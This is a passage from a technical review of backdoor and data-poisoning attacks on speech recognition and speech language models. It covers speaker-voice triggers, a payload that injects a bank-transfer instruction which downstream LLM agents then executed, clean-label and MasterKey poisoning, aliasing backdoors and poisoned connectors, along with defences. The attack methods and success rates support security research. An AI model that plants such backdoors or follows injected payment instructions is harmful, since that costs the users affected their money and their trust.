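Dench turned out to be an unusually easy target. Krčo and colleagues repeated the attack on four other actors and eight models, with these success rates:

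| Model | Dev Patel | Michael Sheen | Naomi Watts | Ryan Gosling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 66.1% | 15.9% | 6.0% | 15.5% |
| Whisper-medium | 54.9% | 70.6% | 48.5% | 65.2% |
| Whisper-large | 96.0% | 91.7% | 70.7% | 88.7% |
| Parakeet | 80.8% | 38.1% | 74.1% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 41.8% | 8.3% | 50.9% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 8.5% | 3.8% | 43.1% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 9.6% | 9.1% | 48.3% | 5.2% |
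| Voxtral-Mini 3B | 24.3% | 6.8% | 23.3% | 21.6% |

No actor was consistently hard to target. Sheen had the highest attack success rate on Whisper-medium but nearly the lowest on every speech language model. Larger versions of Whisper were easier to backdoor, but larger Qwen models were not. On Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, the attack succeeded 92.4% of the time with Dench's voice and between 3.8% and 43.1% of the time with the others. This may be because Krčo and colleagues developed the attack mainly with Dench's voice, so their settings may suit it best. An attacker who wants to use a particular person's voice would have to train the model and test it on held-out recordings before knowing whether the backdoor works.

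The backdoor also has to distinguish the target from people who sound similar. For each target, Krčo and colleagues tested the 16 speakers whose voices were closest by a standard speaker embedding, as well as speakers of the same gender or accent. False activations were rare for most targets, but Whisper-medium's backdoor for Watts activated on 10.9% of clips from the closest voices, spread over 10 of the 16 people. With Whisper-large and Dench, all 22 false activations in the same-accent group came from two people, more than half of their 40 clips. The average rate can therefore be low even when the recogniser hardly works for a few people. The tests didn't include relatives, whose voices are often alike.

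Noise and echoes were a smaller problem. The success rate with Dench on Whisper-medium fell from 90.2% to 81.4% with added noise and to 83.5% with moderate echoes. Over a simulated telephone line, which removes frequencies outside 300 to 3,400 Hz, it averaged 53.2% with a standard deviation of 49.0 points across the three runs. A spread that wide means the backdoor almost always failed in one run and almost always worked in another. An attacker who expects phone calls should be able to find out in advance whether their model's backdoor works over the phone.

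### Three payloads

"I am hacked" is useful for measuring success but would alert the target immediately. Adding or removing "not" is less obvious but harder for the model to learn, because the right output depends on the sentence and only one or two words of the transcript change. Krčo and colleagues therefore multiplied the loss on the changed words by 50. Phase 1 mattered much more for this attack, and skipping it cut the success rate from 35.0% to 12.6%. The model also became worse at transcribing everyone else. Its word error rate on FLEURS rose from 6.7% to 19.7%, which a routine test should catch.

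The most dangerous payload leaves the target's words in place and adds an instruction to transfer $5,000. In a simulated bank, the transcript went to a separate, unmodified language model that could make payments. Whisper-medium added the instruction to 93.2% of Dench's clips and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B to 77.4%, with false activation rates of 1.7% and 3.3%. The language models then made the transfer at these rates, counting only transcripts that contained the instruction:

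| Language model making the payment | Transcript from Whisper-medium | Transcript from Qwen2.5-Omni 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 94.8% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for both steps. Multiplying the rates for the two steps with Whisper-medium gives a transfer on about 77% of Dench's requests with Opus and 45% with Haiku. Even at 45%, five independent requests would lead to at least one transfer about 95% of the time, so the attacker doesn't need a very reliable backdoor. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be more cautious.

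The instruction arrives as part of the user's own request, so the language model has little basis for rejecting it. Asking the user to confirm the payment on a screen would probably prevent most of these transfers. This would be safer than confirmation by voice, because a spoken reply would go through the same compromised recogniser.

### Fine-tuning and voice anonymisation

Krčo and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on three kinds of clean speech: VoxPopuli recordings, celebrity interviews without the target, and celebrity interviews with the target.

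| Model and target | Before | VoxPopuli | Interviews without the target | Interviews with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper-medium, Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

Any of the three removed the backdoor from Whisper, so an attack would depend on the buyer using the model exactly as supplied. The Qwen backdoor was more persistent, and only correctly transcribed speech from the target removed it for both targets. A defender doesn't know who the target is, but a company that builds an assistant for its executives could fine-tune on recordings of all of them. With only two targets tested, it's hard to say how reliable this would be.

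Voice anonymisation changes a recording to hide who is speaking. The McAdams method shifts the frequencies that give a voice its character but keeps the speaker's rhythm and intonation. ASR-BN, a stronger method, generates new speech in a different voice. The McAdams method cut the attack's success rate to between 3.4% and 12.9% for Patel and Watts, and ASR-BN cut it to almost zero.

An attacker who expected this defence could add anonymised clips of the target to Phase 2. The success rate then rose to between 74.0% and 99.1% with McAdams and between 52.6% and 90.5% with ASR-BN. Surprisingly, Watts's anonymised voice activated Whisper-medium's backdoor 99.1% of the time, compared with 66.4% for her real voice in the earlier version. The model may have learned to recognise anonymised speech in general rather than her voice. Krčo and colleagues don't report how often other people's anonymised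 speech activated the backdoor. If it often did, a system that anonymised everyone would produce the payload for everyone, and the attack would no longer be selective.

### Selective, but uneven

When the trigger is a person's natural voice, a defender has no added sound to filter out and no edited recording to detect. Ordinary accuracy tests are also unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the target probably isn't among the test speakers. Even if the target were one of 100 speakers with equal amounts of speech, replacing 90% of their transcripts would raise the average word error rate by only about 0.9 percentage points. Separating the results by speaker would show that the recogniser almost never worked for one person. A company could therefore ask the people most likely to be targets to read a few pages aloud, and check each person's transcripts separately.

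The attacker needs recordings of the target, which are easy to find for an actor or politician. Two minutes of speech would often be available for a private person too, though every target in these experiments was a celebrity. Access to fine-tuning is harder to get. In many of the experiments above, a converted voice requires only poisoned data, but the attacker has to supply converted speech each time. If the trigger is the target's own voice, the attacker can't control when the backdoor activates or count on it working for the person they want. This kind of trigger is therefore better suited to a payload that has to succeed only once, such as a bank transfer, than to one that must alter everything the target says.

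## How does a backdoor enter through training data?

An attacker who has no access to a speech model may still be able to supply some of the speech it is trained on. Developers scrape recordings from the internet, get datasets from public repositories or data companies, and collect smaller sets to fine-tune existing models.

Scraping gives an attacker the least control. Anyone can upload recordings, but the developer decides which to download and may transcribe them with other software, so the attacker can't count on choosing the labels. A few clips also make up a tiny share of a scraped collection. The Whisper attack by Bartolini and colleagues needed about 85 poisoned clips, which was 5% of their small dataset but would be less than 0.01% of VoxCeleb2, which has over a million utterances. But the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share. *DRL-CLBA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues,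 2026) cites a study of text models in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make a large model write nonsense whenever a trigger appeared.

An attacker who compiles a dataset controls its recordings, labels and mix of speakers. *MASTERKEY* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario in which a company's voice login works badly for some accents or age groups, so the attacker releases a poisoned collection of those voices and the company fine-tunes its model on it. Xiong and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who can change a small part of the recordings and their labels but has no access to the model or its training.

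Either attacker loses control once the developer has the data. The developer chooses the network, the training settings and the random seed, and may mix the clips with other data, resample them or cut them up. Cutting alone can spoil an attack. Suppose a 12-second recording contains one 0.22-second click at a random point, and the developer trains on a random three-second piece. That piece contains the whole click only about a quarter of the time. When it doesn't, a model under dirty-label poisoning usually trains on a piece with a wrong label and no trigger.

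### Why correct labels make a trigger harder to learn

Take a simple model that scores each label with a weighted sum of the input, $w\cdot x$, and turns the scores into probabilities. If $p$ is the probability it gives to the label in the training data, the usual loss is $-\log p$, and one training step on a clip changes that label's weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1-p)\,x,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If the clip contains a trigger $\alpha\delta$, the trigger's share of the change is $\eta(1-p)\alpha\delta$. How much the model learns about the trigger therefore depends on how wrong the model still is about the clip.

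Suppose the payload is "deactivate". A dirty-label clip contains the word "activate" but is labelled "deactivate". A partly trained model might give that label a probability of 0.01, so $1-p$ is 0.99. A clean-label clip contains the word "deactivate", and the model might give its label a probability of 0.99, so $1-p$ is 0.01. The trigger then has 99 times as much effect in the dirty-label clip. Another disadvantage of clean-label poisoning is that the training data never pairs the trigger with a word other than "deactivate", which is the combination the attacker will play later.

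Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024) got around this in *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* by making the correct word harder to recognise. Their spoken language understanding system took commands such as "activate the kitchen lights" and output the action, object and location. The attack was meant to turn "activate" into "deactivate" whenever a short car horn sounded. They trained a surrogate model with the victim's architecture on clean data, then used it to find a small perturbation that made each chosen "deactivate" clip resemble "activate" to the surrogate. They then added the horn and left the label unchanged. In the formula, the perturbation lowers $p$, so the horn becomes the easiest way for the victim's model to get the label right.

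The attack was tested with clips chosen at random and with clips that had the highest loss on the surrogate model, which were already closest to being mistaken for "activate".

| Eligible clips poisoned | Dirty label | Clean label, random clips | Clean label, hardest clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.7% | 1.8% | 80.8% |
| 2% | 99.5% | 0.8% | 84.3% |
| 5% | 94.7% | 21.0% | 79.5% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 97.0% | 99.8% |
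| 20% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |

With random clips, clean-label attacks needed a poisoning rate somewhere between 5% and 10% to work well, while dirty-label attacks needed only 1% or 2%. The gap is similar in text models, where clean-label attacks typically need eight to ten times as many poisoned examples as dirty-label attacks, according to *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023). The percentages in the table are shares of the clips the attacker could use, such as the "deactivate" clips for clean-label poisoning, so the shares of the whole dataset are smaller.

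Choosing the hardest clips nearly closes the gap in the table, but the results at low poisoning rates are unreliable. In one run with 1.5% of eligible clips poisoned, the attack succeeded 99.3% of the time. When Li Xinyuan and colleagues repeated it with ten random seeds, the average success rate was 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 28.3 points. With 10% of eligible clips poisoned, the average was 93.5% and the worst run reached 87.9%. This variation matters more to an attacker than to a researcher, because the developer usually trains the final model once and the attacker has to accept the result.

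The attack also left evidence in the training data. The horn worked when it was 20 decibels quieter than the speech during training, but a model trained with it 40 decibels quieter responded less than 6% of the time. An attacker could use a quieter horn after training, since the model trained at 20 decibels still responded 67.0% of the time at 40, when the horn had a hundredth of the power. But the training data has to contain the louder version, which an auditor might hear. Software can also detect the perturbation. A detector built for adversarial noise, which had not been trained on this dataset, removed enough of the poison to cut the attack's success from 99.8% to 1.1% at a 10% poisoning rate. However, Li Xinyuan and colleagues hadn't designed the poison to evade the detector, and a real attacker might.

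### Poison without a trigger, and a trigger without perturbation

In DRL-CLBA, the trigger never appears in the training data, so even an auditor who knew the trigger could not find it there. The attacker hides a trigger sound in a clip of a non-target word and records the internal vector that a surrogate model produces for that clip. The attacker then makes small changes to a clip of the target word until its vector nearly matches the recorded one, which is called a feature collision. The altered clip keeps its correct label, so the victim's model learns to give the target label to any clip with a similar vector, including clips with the hidden trigger.

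Huang and colleagues trained a network to make the changes by trial and error, rewarding it when the vectors moved closer, the audio stayed similar and the surrogate still recognised the right class. The attack succeeded 85.21% to 93.15% of the time on keyword spotting, 85.73% to 92.14% on speaker recognition and 72.17% to 85.56% on emotion recognition. It beat five other clean-label methods in every test but fell short of the 98% or more that Huang and colleagues say dirty-label attacks easily reach.

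The reported poisoning rate is 0.8%, but it isn't clear what that is a share of. One of the speaker datasets has 18,354 clips from 50 people, or about 367 per person. If the rate refers to the whole dataset, the attacker altered about 147 clips, or 40% of the target's clips. If it refers only to the target's clips, the attacker altered about three. Parts of the description fit the second reading, but three clips seem far too few for results this strong.

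Cai and colleagues also tried clean labels with the slowly wavering speech of *Modulation-Based Backdoors*, and do not report adding any adversarial perturbation. With dirty labels and 5% of the data poisoned, the attacks succeeded 94.76% to 99.23% of the time on four speaker identification models. With clean labels and 9% poisoned, the average success rates fell to 76% and 77%.

Their 9% can't be a share of the whole dataset unless the target speaker supplied at least 9% of it. A clean-label attack can poison only the target's clips, so with $N$ equally common labels, its poisoning rate can't exceed $1/N$. For a model with 250 speakers, the limit is 0.4%, even if the attacker alters every recording of the target.

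### Up to 50 targets in one model

With dirty labels, an attacker can poison clips from many speakers and give each trigger its own target. Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, using the clicks of pens, keyboards and computer mice as triggers. They trained a speaker identification model on the 5,994 speakers of VoxCeleb2. For each target, they took 250 other speakers (100 when there were 50 targets), added a click at a random point in 20% of those speakers' clips and relabelled the altered clips as the target.

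They measured the signal-to-noise ratio with the click as the signal. At 0 dB the click is as loud as average speech, at +3 dB it has twice the power, and at −3 dB half. Some models heard every click at 0 dB in training, while others heard a range from −3 to +3 dB. These are average success rates:

| Targets | Training clips poisoned | Trained and tested at 0 dB | Trained on a range, tested at −3 dB | Trained on a range, tested at 0 dB | Trained on a range, tested at +3 dB |
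|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85% | 97.49% | 84.83% | 90.31% | 93.32% |
| 5 | 4.04% | 83.72% | 77.23% | 81.42% | 83.89% |
| 10 | 8.15% | 72.29% | 66.69% | 70.28% | 72.62% |
| 20 | 16.63% | 75.40% | 69.80% | 74.37% | 77.78% |
| 50 | 16.63% | 65.98% | 59.81% | 68.92% | 69.06% |

Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 92.17% to 91.05% at worst. Individual success rates varied widely between clicks, from 45.67% to 95.04% with 50 targets, so an attack on one particular person might succeed less often than the average.

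The drop from 20 targets to 50 may be due mostly to having fewer poisoned clips per click. Both models had 20,700 poisoned clips, or about 1,035 per click with 20 targets and 414 with 50. The drop from one target to five is better evidence that triggers interfere with each other, because the number of clips per click stayed about the same. The car horn in the clean-label attack had about a hundredth of the speech's power, and these clicks are much louder. A quieter click would presumably do worse.

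Fortier and colleagues then used the same click for all 20 targets. It produced the intended target 5.08% of the time, about the 5% expected by chance, and one of the other 19 targets 94.71% of the time. The model had learned to associate the click with all 20 people, and nothing in the click indicated which one was intended. An attacker who wants to choose which target to impersonate therefore needs a separate trigger for each.

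### When the person to impersonate isn't in the data

Dirty-label attacks are harder against speaker verification, because customers can enrol after developers have trained the network. The attacker needs a label to attach to the poisoned clips, but a customer who isn't in the training data has no label. The attacker instead has to make the trigger's embedding land near templates that nobody has created yet.

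The obvious approach is to add one trigger to some clips from every training speaker. *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports earlier results for this approach. On TIMIT, a collection of sentences read by 630 Americans, it never succeeded. On VoxCeleb it succeeded 99.5% of the time, but the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) rose from 12.0% to 21.1%. Training pushes the system's representations of different speakers apart, while the shared trigger pulls them together. If the first effect is stronger, the trigger ends up near one speaker at most, but if the second is stronger, everybody starts to sound alike to the system, which its owner would probably notice.

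### One trigger for each cluster of voices

Zhai and colleagues avoided the conflict in *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* (2020) by using several triggers. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker computes an embedding for each training speaker and groups similar voices into clusters.
2. Each cluster gets its own trigger, which Wang and colleagues describe as a fixed tone.
3. The attacker adds the tone to some clips from every speaker in the cluster and leaves the speaker labels unchanged.
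4. The victim trains the model, which learns to place each tone near the voices in its cluster.
5. A new customer enrols. The attacker claims to be that customer and plays the tones one after another, hoping that the customer's voice is close enough to one of the clusters.

The attacker doesn't need to have a recording of the customer or know which cluster is the right one. With 20 clusters, the attack succeeded against 63.5% of targets on TIMIT and 52.0% on VoxCeleb, and the equal error rate rose by only one percentage point on each dataset.

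Guo and colleagues calculate that an attacker with 40 six-second triggers needs $40\times 6 = 240$ seconds, or four minutes, to play them all. Twenty triggers would take two minutes. A limit on attempts may be a bigger obstacle than the time, since many login systems lock an account after a few failures. Suppose a bank allows three attempts and each vulnerable customer matches only one of the 20 tones. An attacker who picks tones at random would then succeed about 10% of the time on TIMIT instead of 63.5%.

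The method also depends on new customers sounding like someone in the training data. Fortier and colleagues say it didn't work on VoxCeleb2, so they tested the most favourable version they could think of, in which the "cluster" was just the training speaker most similar to the victim. They compared 1,211 enrolled people with the 5,994 training speakers and picked the 20 most similar pairs. Several attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time when the similarity was above 0.80, but others failed. One pair had a similarity of 0.98, which is high enough that the same person may have been in both collections.

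Most enrolled people had a similarity of only 0.50 to 0.70 to their closest training speaker, and attacks succeeded much less often in that range. When Fortier and colleagues reused their 20-target identification model without choosing the pairs in advance, most attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time. Choosing the pairs in advance requires a recording of the victim, which removes the main advantage of using clusters, that the attacker doesn't need one.

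### One voice for everyone

Zhao and colleagues tried to use the attacker's own voice as a speaker-based trigger that would match any customer. Their best version added a term to the training loss that pulled the attacker's clips towards the average embedding of every other speaker. It succeeded 92.0% of the time on TIMIT and 87.4% on VoxCeleb, but it requires control of the training process. The version closest to ordinary data poisoning put the attacker's clips among those of other speakers without changing the loss, and it succeeded only 10.2% to 36.1% of the time. This is probably because the attacker's clips then belonged to different speakers, so training pushed them apart.

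MasterKey also puts a single voice under many names, but the voice is an artificial one that starts out as close as possible to everybody. The attacker uses a surrogate model to compute an average embedding $c_j$ for each of $T$ speakers, then looks for the point with the smallest distance to all of them. If the distances are squared, that point is simply the average:

$$e_p = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} c_j.$$

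An average voice is more similar to each person's voice than people's voices are to each other. If all embeddings have length one and two different speakers have an average cosine similarity of $\rho$, the average voice has a similarity of about $\sqrt{\rho}$ to a typical speaker, which is 0.5 when $\rho = 0.25$. Poisoning therefore has to raise the similarity by less than it would with an ordinary person's voice or a tone.

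A speech generator turns the embedding into a spoken sentence such as "my voice is my password", and the attacker adds copies of it to each training speaker's recordings under that speaker's name. To log in, the attacker gives a customer's name and plays a clip of about three seconds. The wording makes little difference, since the attack succeeded at least 98.4% of the time on all five models, each trained on a different sentence.

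Guo and colleagues fine-tuned six pre-trained models on the poisoned data, using an amount of poison equal to 15% of each speaker's audio. They then tried to impersonate 310 people who weren't in that data.

| Model | Success before poisoning | Success after poisoning | Equal error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Vector | 0% | 100% | 4.75% → 5.67% |
| VGG-M | 52.2% | 87.5% | 9.37% → 8.46% |
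| ResNet-50 | 4.68% | 78.3% | 6.37% → 8.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 0% | 72.4% | 7.83% → 6.8% |
| AERT | 0% | 77.8% | 11.3% → 7.5% |
| ECAPA | 64.1% | 79.6% | 5.56% → 9.63% |

Two of the models accepted the average voice more than half the time without a backdoor, so poisoning explains only part of their results. These figures may also be too high because Guo and colleagues counted any similarity above 0.75 as a success for every model, whereas a real system would set its threshold to suit the model. By the formula above, an average voice reaches 0.75 when different speakers have a similarity of about 0.56, and a system with speakers that similar would probably need a stricter threshold.

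The same problem affects the results at low poisoning rates. Guo and colleagues report that three of four models still had success rates above 40% at a 1% poisoning rate. One of the three was VGG-M, whose success rate fell as low as 43% at the lower poisoning rates, below the 52.2% it had before any poisoning. The results for ResNet-50 and AERT are more convincing because both had success rates near zero before poisoning. D-Vector had perfect success at a 15% poisoning rate but dropped to zero at rates below 9%.

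The attack worked reasonably well outside digital files. Success rates were mostly above 80% when a loudspeaker played the voice up to a metre from a phone, and averaged more than 60% over a phone call. Cai and colleagues also open with the example of a stranger breaking into a bank account, but they tested models that choose among known speakers, so their results don't show whether a voice with a slow waver could match a customer who enrols later.

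MasterKey probably needs an attacker who can supply a whole dataset, such as a data company, rather than someone who uploads a few clips to a public collection. In another test, Guo and colleagues enrolled 921 people in a model and fine-tuned it on poisoned sets of different sizes. The attack voice matched 201 of the 921 when the set had 100 speakers, 245 with 200 speakers, 862 with 300 and all 921 with 400. The attack also failed completely on D-Vector when fewer than 75% of the speakers had poisoned recordings.

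The poison is also fairly easy to notice when comparing speakers, because the same voice appears under hundreds of names. Guo and colleagues searched 2,550 clips for those closest to the average embedding and found all 50 poisoned ones without discarding any real speech. A developer who listened to one speaker at a time could miss the pattern, although the poisoned clip would still not sound like the speaker on its label.

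## How can a backdoor enter through a reused model or at voice enrolment?

Developers often download a pretrained speech model and fine-tune it for their own task. An attacker who publishes such a model has an advantage over one who poisons a dataset, because they can repeat the training, test each result and release the version in which the backdoor works best. However, fine-tuning the model on other data may remove the backdoor.

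In *Aliasing Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared four ways to plant a backdoor in a small image classifier. They measured the attacks' success before and after fine-tuning every layer.

| Method | Time to plant | Success before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: retrain on poisoned data | 2.7 hours | 99.54% | 23.52% |
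| Latent Backdoor: retrain, tying the trigger to internal vectors | 3 hours | 95.41% | 24.27% |
| TrojanNet: attach a small network | 1 minute | 100% | 0.54% |
| Aliasing backdoor: alter the filters of an early layer | 14 seconds | – | 98.90% |

The aliasing backdoor has no figure before fine-tuning because the attacker plants it before the model has any of the victim's labels to target. Results on images may not carry over to speech, but retraining can remove speech backdoors too. Krčo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean speech removed the backdoor from Whisper, though not always from Qwen.

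### Attaching a small network

An attacker can leave the original weights alone and attach a small network $g$ that responds only to the trigger. In simplified form, the combined model is

$$F(x) = f(x) + g(x), \qquad g(x) \approx 0 \ \text{ without the trigger}.$$

The original network $f$ still processes ordinary inputs, so clean performance hardly changes. TrojanNet reduced the image classifier's accuracy by only 0.10 percentage points. However, Wei and colleagues point out that a developer can find the extra branch by comparing the model's architecture with its specification.

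In speech recognition, Zong, Chow and colleagues (2023) also avoided retraining the target. Their attack, *TrojanModel*, inserts a trojan into the acoustic model, the part of a recogniser that turns sound into scores for letters or speech sounds. The trigger is an unsuspicious sound, such as background music. They report high success rates with a negligible effect on ordinary performance, and the attack also worked when a loudspeaker played the audio to a microphone.

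### Exploiting a layer that skips samples

Many networks shorten their input early on by computing an output only every few samples. The interval is called the stride. Wav2Vec2, a widely used speech model, takes 16,000 samples a second, and the layer that Wei and colleagues attacked has a stride of five, so each of its filters produces 3,200 outputs a second. At that rate, a pattern that repeats 3,000 times a second looks the same as one that repeats 200 times:

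$$\cos\!\left(2\pi\cdot 3000\cdot\tfrac{n}{3200}\right) = \cos\!\left(2\pi\cdot 200\cdot\tfrac{n}{3200}\right) \quad \text{for every whole number } n.$$

This effect is called aliasing, and it also makes wheels in films appear to turn backwards. Signal processing software normally removes the high frequencies first, but strided layers don't.

The aliasing backdoor makes this weakness worse in a way that the attacker can exploit. A filter $w$ multiplies a short window of samples $v$ and adds up the results. The attacker replaces $w$ with $w' = wP$, where each row of the matrix $P$ sums to one and blends a sample with its neighbours. Since

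$$w'v = (wP)v = w(Pv),$$

the altered filter behaves like the original filter applied to slightly blended audio. Neighbouring samples in ordinary recordings tend to be similar, so blending changes little. An attacker can, however, construct a recording whose samples vary sharply, so that the layer's output resembles its output for a different recording. The attacker needs no speech data to find $P$. Two arbitrary inputs are enough, and on images even random noise worked.

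The attacker uses no fixed trigger but computes a new perturbation for each recording, so the attack resembles an adversarial example. The altered filters still make a large difference, since the same procedure succeeded 98.90% of the time on the altered image classifier and only 31.87% on the unaltered one.

In the speech test, the attacker hid ten commands, including "open my door", in nine songs. The recogniser transcribed the hidden command 93% of the time. Its word error rate on ordinary speech was 17.8%, 1.2 percentage points worse than a clean model's. The added noise was noticeable, with about 1.6 times the power of the song. Wei and colleagues say the noise resembles a bad transmission and the commands are hard to make out, so a listener would probably blame the equipment before suspecting an attack.

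The evidence that this backdoor survives fine-tuning is weaker for speech than for images. Wei and colleagues froze Wav2Vec2's encoder during fine-tuning, so training never changed the altered filters. They were following the model's official instructions, as many developers would. On images, they fine-tuned the whole network in eight combinations of model and dataset, and the attack still succeeded 70% to 97% of the time. They suggest that the altered filters survive because early layers receive small updates and the filters add little to the training loss. The same might be true of a speech encoder, but their speech experiment doesn't test it.

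### Poisoning one part of a speech language model

Developers often assemble speech language models from parts made by different people. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier and colleagues tested which part a backdoor depends on. Their system had an audio encoder (WavLM), a three-layer connector and a small language model (TinyLlama). They froze TinyLlama's original weights and trained small adapters added to it. The trigger was a 220-millisecond typewriter click, as loud as average speech. One backdoor made the system write "This is a malicious sentence", and another made it label the speaker's emotion "angry".

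When they poisoned the data for the whole system, the transcription attack succeeded 99.2% of the time and the emotion attack 93.7%. They then varied the treatment of each part. In the table, "poisoned" parts were trained on poisoned data and "retrained clean" parts on clean data. "Clean, frozen" parts were taken from a clean model and "reused" parts from the fully backdoored system, and both were left unchanged.

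| Encoder | Connector | Language model | Transcription attack success | Emotion attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Poisoned | Poisoned | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Clean, frozen | Poisoned | Poisoned | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Poisoned | Clean, frozen | Poisoned | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | Clean, frozen | 97.2% | 84.0% |
| Poisoned | Clean, frozen | Clean, frozen | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Clean, frozen | Poisoned | Clean, frozen | 59.0% | 85.3% |
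| Clean, frozen | Clean, frozen | Poisoned | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| Reused | Retrained clean | Retrained clean | 0.0% | 63.5% |
| Retrained clean | Reused | Retrained clean | 0.0% | 19.1% |
| Retrained clean | Retrained clean | Reused | 0.0% | 17.2% |

A single clean part gave almost no protection, lowering attack success by less than ten percentage points. Only the encoder could sustain both backdoors almost fully on its own. This makes sense because it processes the sound first and can exaggerate the click for the later parts.

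A poisoned connector worked with a clean encoder, which is more surprising because the click barely changed the encoder's output in a clean system. The connector must have learned to use that small difference, just as a backdoored recogniser can use traces of a speaker's voice. The language model could also use this difference for emotion, where the answer is a single label, but not to replace a whole transcript.

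The last three rows most closely match the case where a developer downloads one backdoored part and trains the rest on clean data. Nearly every attack failed in these rows. The 19.1% and 17.2% for emotion may partly reflect ordinary errors, since emotion recognition makes many mistakes even without a backdoor. If those two systems spread their ordinary errors evenly over the wrong emotions, they would label about 6% and 9% of the other clips "angry" without any backdoor. Real errors aren't evenly spread, so it is hard to say how much of the backdoor remained. The 63.5% for the reused encoder is far too high to be explained by ordinary errors.

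### Why the emotion backdoor survived

A reused encoder still reacts to the click because nobody has retrained it. Fortier and colleagues measured the reaction by comparing the vectors for the same clip with and without the click. A cosine similarity of 1 means they point in the same direction. At the poisoned encoder's output, the average similarity was 0.62 for the transcription backdoor and 0.77 to 0.87 for the emotion, gender and age backdoors. The connector, trained on clean data, then raised the similarity to almost 1 for transcription, gender and age. For emotion, it rose only to 0.93, so part of the difference reached the language model.

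The payload may be part of the reason. The transcription backdoor needs the new connector and language model to produce a sentence that never appears in their clean training data, whereas "angry" is an ordinary label. If the poisoned encoder moves clips containing the click close to genuinely angry ones, a connector that has never encountered the click may still learn to associate that region with "angry". But this can't be the whole explanation, because "female" is also an ordinary label and the gender backdoor did not survive.

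Fortier and colleagues suggest that ambiguous labels help a backdoor survive clean training. A clean system identified gender correctly about 98% of the time or more but emotion only 61.2% of the time, since the same recording can plausibly sound angry or afraid. Clean training therefore provides weaker evidence against a false "angry" label than against a false "female" one. This explanation fits the results on all four tasks but remains a hypothesis. The emotion data came from 91 actors repeating the same 12 sentences, while the other tasks used audiobooks or celebrity recordings, so the amount and variety of clean data could also have affected the result. A fairer test would add noise to the gender labels and check whether the gender backdoor then survived too.

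Training the other parts of a voice system on clean data may not make a suspect downloaded encoder safe. Anger detection in a call centre would be more at risk than dictation.

### Why clustering missed the poisoned clips

Activation clustering is a defence for finding poisoned clips in the training data. The defender collects every clip with a given label, computes the model's internal vector for each one and sorts the vectors into two groups. The clips in a poisoned class have the same label for different reasons, so one group should contain the real examples and the other the poisoned ones.

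When Fortier and colleagues tried this on the encoder's vectors, it failed for all four backdoors. In the transcription, emotion and age attacks, one group was mostly men and the other mostly women. In the age attack, one group was 98% male, and 35% of its clips carried the click. In the gender attack, the poisoned clips were men labelled "female", so a split by sex would have exposed them, but the groups in that attack didn't follow sex.

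The failure follows from how the grouping works. The algorithm looks for the split that most reduces the squared distances within each group. If a share $p$ of the clips lies at a distance $d$ from the rest, separating them reduces the average squared distance by

$$p(1-p)\,d^2.$$

For transcription, the researchers mixed 500 poisoned clips with 10,000 clean ones, so $p(1-p)$ is about 0.045, where $p$ is the poisoned share. If half the speakers are women, the same product for sex is 0.25. To account for more of the variance in the vectors than sex does, the click would have to move them about 2.3 times as far as the difference between male and female voices. An encoder trained for several speech tasks stores a lot of information about the voice, so a small number of poisoned clips can easily go unnoticed.

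Splitting the clips into four groups worked better than splitting them into two, and it isolated the poisoned clips in one group in every attack. But the researchers chose four by trial and error, knowing which clips were poisoned. A defender would also have to decide which of the four groups to delete. In the emotion attack, 84% of the clips in one group were of the sentence "It's eleven o'clock", spoken by 72 actors, and that group might look more suspicious than the one containing the poisoned clips.

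### A poisoned connector

A connector is a small file compared with an encoder or a language model, so a developer might download both of those from their official sources and take the connector from a stranger. Wang and colleagues exploited this to attack multimodal models, which accept images, audio and text. They kept the encoder and the language model clean and frozen, and trained only the connector to map poisoned examples to a small region of the language model's input space. Vectors in that region make the language model write "This is a backdoor".

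The attacker computes the region's centre and later changes a picture or sound until the connector maps it there. Audio activated the backdoor 95.0% to 99.8% of the time on two models with simple connectors, PandaGPT and NExT-GPT. ChatBridge, which has a more complicated connector, was harder to attack. A backdoor planted with images responded to audio 61.0% of the time.

The poisoned connector contributes less than these numbers suggest. When Wang and colleagues optimised audio against a clean PandaGPT connector, they got the payload 98.5% of the time, compared with 99.2% for the backdoor planted with images. They say attacking the clean connector requires feedback from the running system, while their attack prepares its inputs offline. But an attacker with a copy of a public connector could presumably prepare inputs offline too. The backdoor made more difference for image inputs, raising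 success from 81.5% to 99.5%.

The audio was also unlike the typewriter click, as it consisted of everyday sounds rather than speech. The attacker altered the features that the software extracts from a recording, not the waveform. An attacker would still have to turn those altered features into a sound that worked through a loudspeaker.

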